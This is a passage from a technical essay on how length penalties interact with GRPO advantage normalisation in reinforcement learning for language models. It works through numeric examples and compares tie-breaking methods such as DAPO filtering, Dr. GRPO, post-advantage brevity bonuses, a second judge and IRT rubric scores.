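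The size of the penalty does matter in mixed groups. If the 200-token answer is wrong and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the correct ones get +0.63, +0.58 and +0.53. The gap between the 400-token and 800-token answers is 0.10, compared with 1.79 when all four answers are correct. The penalty therefore has very little effect on problems the model sometimes gets wrong, even though it alone determines the advantages on problems the model always gets right.

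If all four answers are wrong, the advantages again range from +1.34 to −1.34, and the shortest wrong answer gets the strongest reinforcement. On hard problems, a plain length penalty therefore trains the model to give short wrong answers. The rule in *Think When You Need* avoids this by giving all wrong answers the same reward.

That rule still has the problem when every answer in a group is correct. It rewards correct answers by their rank in length, so four of them get the same advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45 even if their lengths are 200, 201, 202 and 203 tokens. When computing rewards, the researchers added two artificial answers to each group, one wrong and one correct but as long as possible. If all the real answers are correct, these additions raise their rewards by the same amount, and the increase cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. With the settings used in the maths experiments,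 the advantages of the shortest and longest correct answers differ by 0.23 when half the group is correct and by 3.06 when the whole group is.

### Dropping the group or dropping the division

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops groups in which every answer has the same reward. Training loses nothing except the compute used to generate the answers. The filter protects against the length effect only if it checks the primary reward alone. After a per-token penalty, the four correct answers have four different rewards, so a filter that checks the final reward would keep the group.

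DAPO also has a softer length penalty, which applies only to very long answers. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that starts at 6,144 tokens and rises to a full point at 8,192. Most tied groups stay tied under this rule, but when only one answer in a tied group passes 6,144 tokens, even a small penalty greatly lowers its advantage. Suppose eight answers all have perfect scores and one of them runs to 6,200 tokens. It loses 0.03 points, and its advantage becomes −2.47, while the other seven get +0.35. At 7,500 tokens it would lose 0.66 points and get the same −2.47.

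Another 2025 variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the group's spread. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the four correct answers then get +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, while answers in a group that is half right and half wrong get about ±0.5. Length therefore has only the small effect that the developer intended. But the developer has to choose the penalty's size carefully, because it now affects every group.

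The remedy may weaken late in training. Adam, a common optimizer, rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. If the model solves nearly every problem, most of the remaining gradient comes from length, and Adam could scale that gradient back up.

Removing the division also doesn't stop a penalty from reversing the order of answers with close quality scores. Suppose answers of 800, 600, 400 and 200 tokens score 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66. A penalty of 0.0002 per token changes the rewards to 0.56, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. The best answer was 0.03 above the group's average and is now 0.03 below it, so training makes it less likely.

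### Penalties that apply only to some answers

Mu and colleagues apply their length reward only to correct answers on problems that the model usually solves. Within fixed limits, a correct answer gains reward if it is shorter than the average correct answer and loses reward if it is longer. The model can then learn to be brief from groups of correct answers, which would otherwise be wasted.

Mu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Among the checkpoints that lost less than a point on a validation set, they kept the one with the shortest answers. With training responses capped at 8,192 tokens, average length on four maths benchmarks fell by 25.8%. With a cap of 4,096, it fell by 20.1%, but average accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 62.6% for a model trained under the same cap without the length reward. On MATH-500, answers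 became 40% shorter and accuracy dropped from 87.3% to 83.6%, a larger loss than their description of performance as closely maintained suggests.

A stricter set of conditions comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*. They trained a model called ARBITER to judge solutions to programming contests. The model decides whether a program is correct and, if not, tries to write an input that breaks it. A full success earns 1 point, and a failed attempt to break a faulty program earns at most 0.2. An attempt loses 0.6 points for length only if it meets three conditions:

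- it earned at least 0.9 before the penalty;
- at least a quarter of the group shares the highest reward;
- it is longer than the upper quartile of the attempts with that reward.

The first condition exempts failed attempts from the penalty, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. The second exempts rare successes on hard problems, where a long attempt may have been necessary. A penalised success still gets at least 0.3 points, more than a failed attempt to break the program can earn.

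A successful attempt that is penalized for length can end up below the group's average. If seven of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other scores 0.2, the penalty reduces the two longest successes to 0.4 and the group's average to 0.75. Training then makes those two successful attempts less likely.

Without any length control, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 training steps, and the share of attempts that ran out of time or otherwise aborted rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. In another run, with the length penalty active at every step, the median response shrank from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens, at which point the model broke 62.3% of faulty programs. As the median length fell further to 12,900 tokens, the success rate dropped to 59.1% and the median number of turns in which the model used its tools fell from 10 to 7.

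These figures compare two points in a single run, so something other than shorter responses could have caused the 3.2-point drop. The run also doesn't test the three conditions, because its penalty still used the upper quartile and differed mainly in never switching off. Deng and colleagues responded by alternating phases with and without the penalty. Compared with no length control, this shortened responses, reduced timeouts and avoided a late fall in average reward.

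### Letting quality decide the direction

Most of these rules add length to the reward before GRPO computes advantages. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) instead compute each answer's advantage from quality alone, then add a bonus to above-average answers that are shorter than the average length of that group. The bonus cannot change the sign of any answer's advantage.

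The bonus is larger when the better answers are closer in quality. Suppose four answers score 0.90, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.32, and the second is shorter than the first by enough to earn half the full bonus. With the settings used in the main experiments, the second answer's advantage rises from 0.23 to 0.36, passing the first answer's 0.25. If the second answer had scored 0.70, its advantage would rise from 0.10 to 0.20, still below the first answer's 0.30.

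They compared this method with two that put length into the reward, using the same training data and choosing settings that gave similar lengths. One was GR³, the reward-rescaling method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, and the other was GRLC, a method from NVIDIA. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs and three tests of instruction following, hard prompts and creative writing:

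| Training | Average score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 |
| Bonus after computing advantages | 32.3 | 2,845 |

The new method cut length by about a third and kept the whole gain from training, while the other two methods lost about a quarter of the gain. A larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, showed a similar pattern in a single run. Both models scored lower on instruction following than they had before training, which the average doesn't show. Most of that drop had already occurred with the quality reward alone.

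To find out why GR³ lost quality, Weng and colleagues applied it to stored answers and counted how often it changed the sign of an answer's advantage. With detailed quality scores, this happened to 11.7% of answers on average. When they converted the same scores to 0 or 1, the rate fell to 0.3%. They then retrained with GR³ but set the reversed advantages to zero. The share of the quality gain that survived rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, so reversals explain only part of the loss.

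The 0.3% figure doesn't show that length penalties are safe with right-or-wrong rewards, because the conversion gave the better answers in each group a 1 and the rest a 0. Even a group of eight correct answers would be split into 1s and 0s. The count also leaves out advantages that start at zero. In ordinary maths training, length determines the advantages in groups where they would otherwise all be zero.

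In one ablation, moving the bonus back into the reward kept 87.9% of the quality gain. Allowing the bonus for below-average answers lowered that share to 74.6%. Using a fixed bonus instead of one that adapted to the quality gap kept 82.0%. None of the runs divided by the group's spread, so they don't show how much omitting that step contributed.

The table below shows what several of these rules do to the four correct answers.

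| Rule | 200 tokens | 400 tokens | 600 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, or tied groups dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length penalty of any size, divided by the spread | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Penalty of 0.0001 per token, no division | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 off successes above the upper quartile, divided by the spread | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
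| Bonus only for answers already above average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that the method of Weng and colleagues doesn't break exact ties, because no answer is above average and so none gets a bonus. It works on near-ties, where it relies on the quality scores to rank the answers correctly. In the earlier group where two long correct answers scored 9.6 and two short ones 9.0, the short answers are below average, so they get no bonus and still rank below the long ones. A method that uses quality scores to choose which answers to favor will also preserve any length preference hidden in those scores.

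### Asking a second judge

ConRub-Med breaks exact ties with another judgement instead of length. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,166 prompts, most of them medical, each with a rubric of up to twelve criteria. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The reward was the average mark, minus a penalty for very long answers.

When all eight answers to a prompt got the same reward, the method split them at random into four pairs. Qwen3-32B compared each pair in both orders, using a different prompt, and could also call the answers the same. If it picked the same winner both times, that answer got an advantage of +1 and the other got −1. All other answers got 0. Since the method sets these advantages directly, it does not divide by a spread, and a verdict on one pair does not affect the other six answers.

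Exact ties became more common as the model improved, rising from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. By then, 85% of the tied groups consisted entirely of perfect scores. Ties were much rarer than in the maths datasets because a rubric with a dozen criteria has many more possible scores than a right-or-wrong check.

The second judge rarely broke the ties:

| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
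|---|---|---|
| Judge calls the answers the same | 2,923 | 86.3% |
| Verdict changes when the order changes | 314 | 9.3% |
| Same winner in both orders | 120 | 3.5% |
| Invalid output | 31 | 0.9% |

The longer answer won 60 of the 120 accepted comparisons. With so few comparisons, the judge's true rate of choosing the longer answer could be anywhere from about 41% to 59%, but even the top of that range is below the 63% estimated for the lawyers. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the second judge, it broke ties in 31% of tied groups instead of 11%, and the longer answer won 47% of the accepted comparisons, so neither judge would have pushed the model toward longer answers.

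Adding the second judge raised the score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, from 36.40 to 38.98. Responses in the last tenth of training averaged 4,481 tokens, compared with 4,738 without the second judge. The average over six medical benchmarks barely changed, from 51.5 to 51.8, while the score on an instruction-following test rose from 44.4 to 74.7.

The tie-breaking is unlikely to explain all of this. Only 90 groups, or 0.6% of the total, received any signal from the second judge, and each version was trained once. The untrained model scored 87.3 on the instruction-following test, so both runs lowered the score, one far more than the other. A 30-point difference from so few comparisons could easily be variation between runs. Repeating both versions with several seeds would settle the matter. A run that gave random winners to the same number of pairs would also settle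 it, by separating the effect of the judge's choices from that of any extra signal.

The effect of the verdicts depends heavily on how they are used in training. In another run, Zhu and colleagues used the same procedure to find winners but trained on them with an added DPO loss. That model scored 17.5 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 36.4 for the model that ignored ties. This was also a single run, with one setting of the DPO loss.

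### Ties that exist only in the score

Breaking ties by brevity assumes that the tied answers are equally good. Zhu and colleagues describe a tie in which they weren't. The scoring judge found that two answers to a question about radiation dose met all seven criteria, and both got a perfect reward, even though one criterion required the correct value and only one answer gave it. That answer was 2.14 millirem per hour, while the other multiplied by an unnecessary 3,600 and got 7,690. The second comparison caught the error with the answers in either order, whereas a rule that preferred the shorter answer would not have taken it into account.

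Such cases seem to have been rare in that dataset. Applying a brevity rule to every tied pair would have contradicted an accepted verdict in 60 of 3,388 pairs, or 1.8%. A stronger judge would probably have found more differences, as GPT-5.1 did. The risk is greater with a pass-or-fail check, where a brevity rule would train the model to leave out useful extras, such as how a warm kitchen affects dough.

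Developers can sometimes get a finer score from verdicts they already have. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat rubric criteria like exam questions of varying difficulty. For each answer, they estimate the quality level that best explains which criteria it passed and failed. Two answers that each pass six criteria can get different rewards if they pass different ones. In a version where the criteria differed only in difficulty, the method separated 83.3% of pairs with equal pass counts in a medical dataset and 39.3% in a science dataset.

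That doesn't establish that those answers differed in quality, because the separation depends on the curve that links quality to the chance of passing a criterion. The method separated the pairs with a normal curve, but they all stayed tied with the logistic curve $\sigma$, which has a very similar shape.

Yazdani and colleagues also hid one criterion at a time and used the others to predict which answers would pass it. The full method ranked the answers no better than a plain average of the other verdicts. Both scored 65.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training with the finer reward raised the share of criteria that answers met by 1.7 points, averaged over four datasets, but again with only one run per method. If the finer reward wrongly separates any answers in a group that would otherwise tie, GRPO would turn those differences into full-strength training signals, as it does with differences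 in length.

### How short answers can get

Giving every tie to the shorter answer pushed the length weight below zero in the 1,000-pair example. The rules for GRPO also have no built-in stopping point, because they compare each answer with others in its group and still reward the shortest when answers have shrunk from 800 tokens to 80. The quartile in *Beyond the Verdict* also shifts as answers get shorter, because the method recomputes it at every step. This may be why the median kept falling in the run where the penalty never switched off.

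For problems with a checkable answer, mistakes eventually limit how short responses become. Once responses are too short to reach the right answer reliably, groups contain both right and wrong answers again, and correctness dominates the advantages. *Think When You Need* shows signs of this. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by 42% on MATH-500 but by only 23% on the harder problems of AIME 2024, where accuracy stayed at 28.0%. However, this limit takes effect only after the model has started to make mistakes, and only on training problems. A model that has learned to skip its checks on easy problems may also skip them on unfamiliar ones.

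Shortening is less restrained when no program can check the answer. In another experiment, Yang, Lin and Yu trained two models on general instructions, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, and gave the better answer a bonus if it was also shorter. With a large bonus, the written reasoning before the answers shrank almost to nothing. The judge still rated the larger model above one trained without the bonus, so the reasoning may have been unnecessary for those prompts. A smaller bonus shortened the reasoning more slowly and led to answers that the judge rated higher.

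For the bread question, "Yeast makes gas" is correct and three words long. If correctness is the only primary label, it ties with the forty-word reply and wins because it is shorter, although it leaves out the gluten that traps the gas. A developer could prevent this by making completeness part of the primary label, or by giving no further reward for brevity below a set length. The second option is simpler, but a forty-word threshold that suits the bread question may be far too low for a legal memo.
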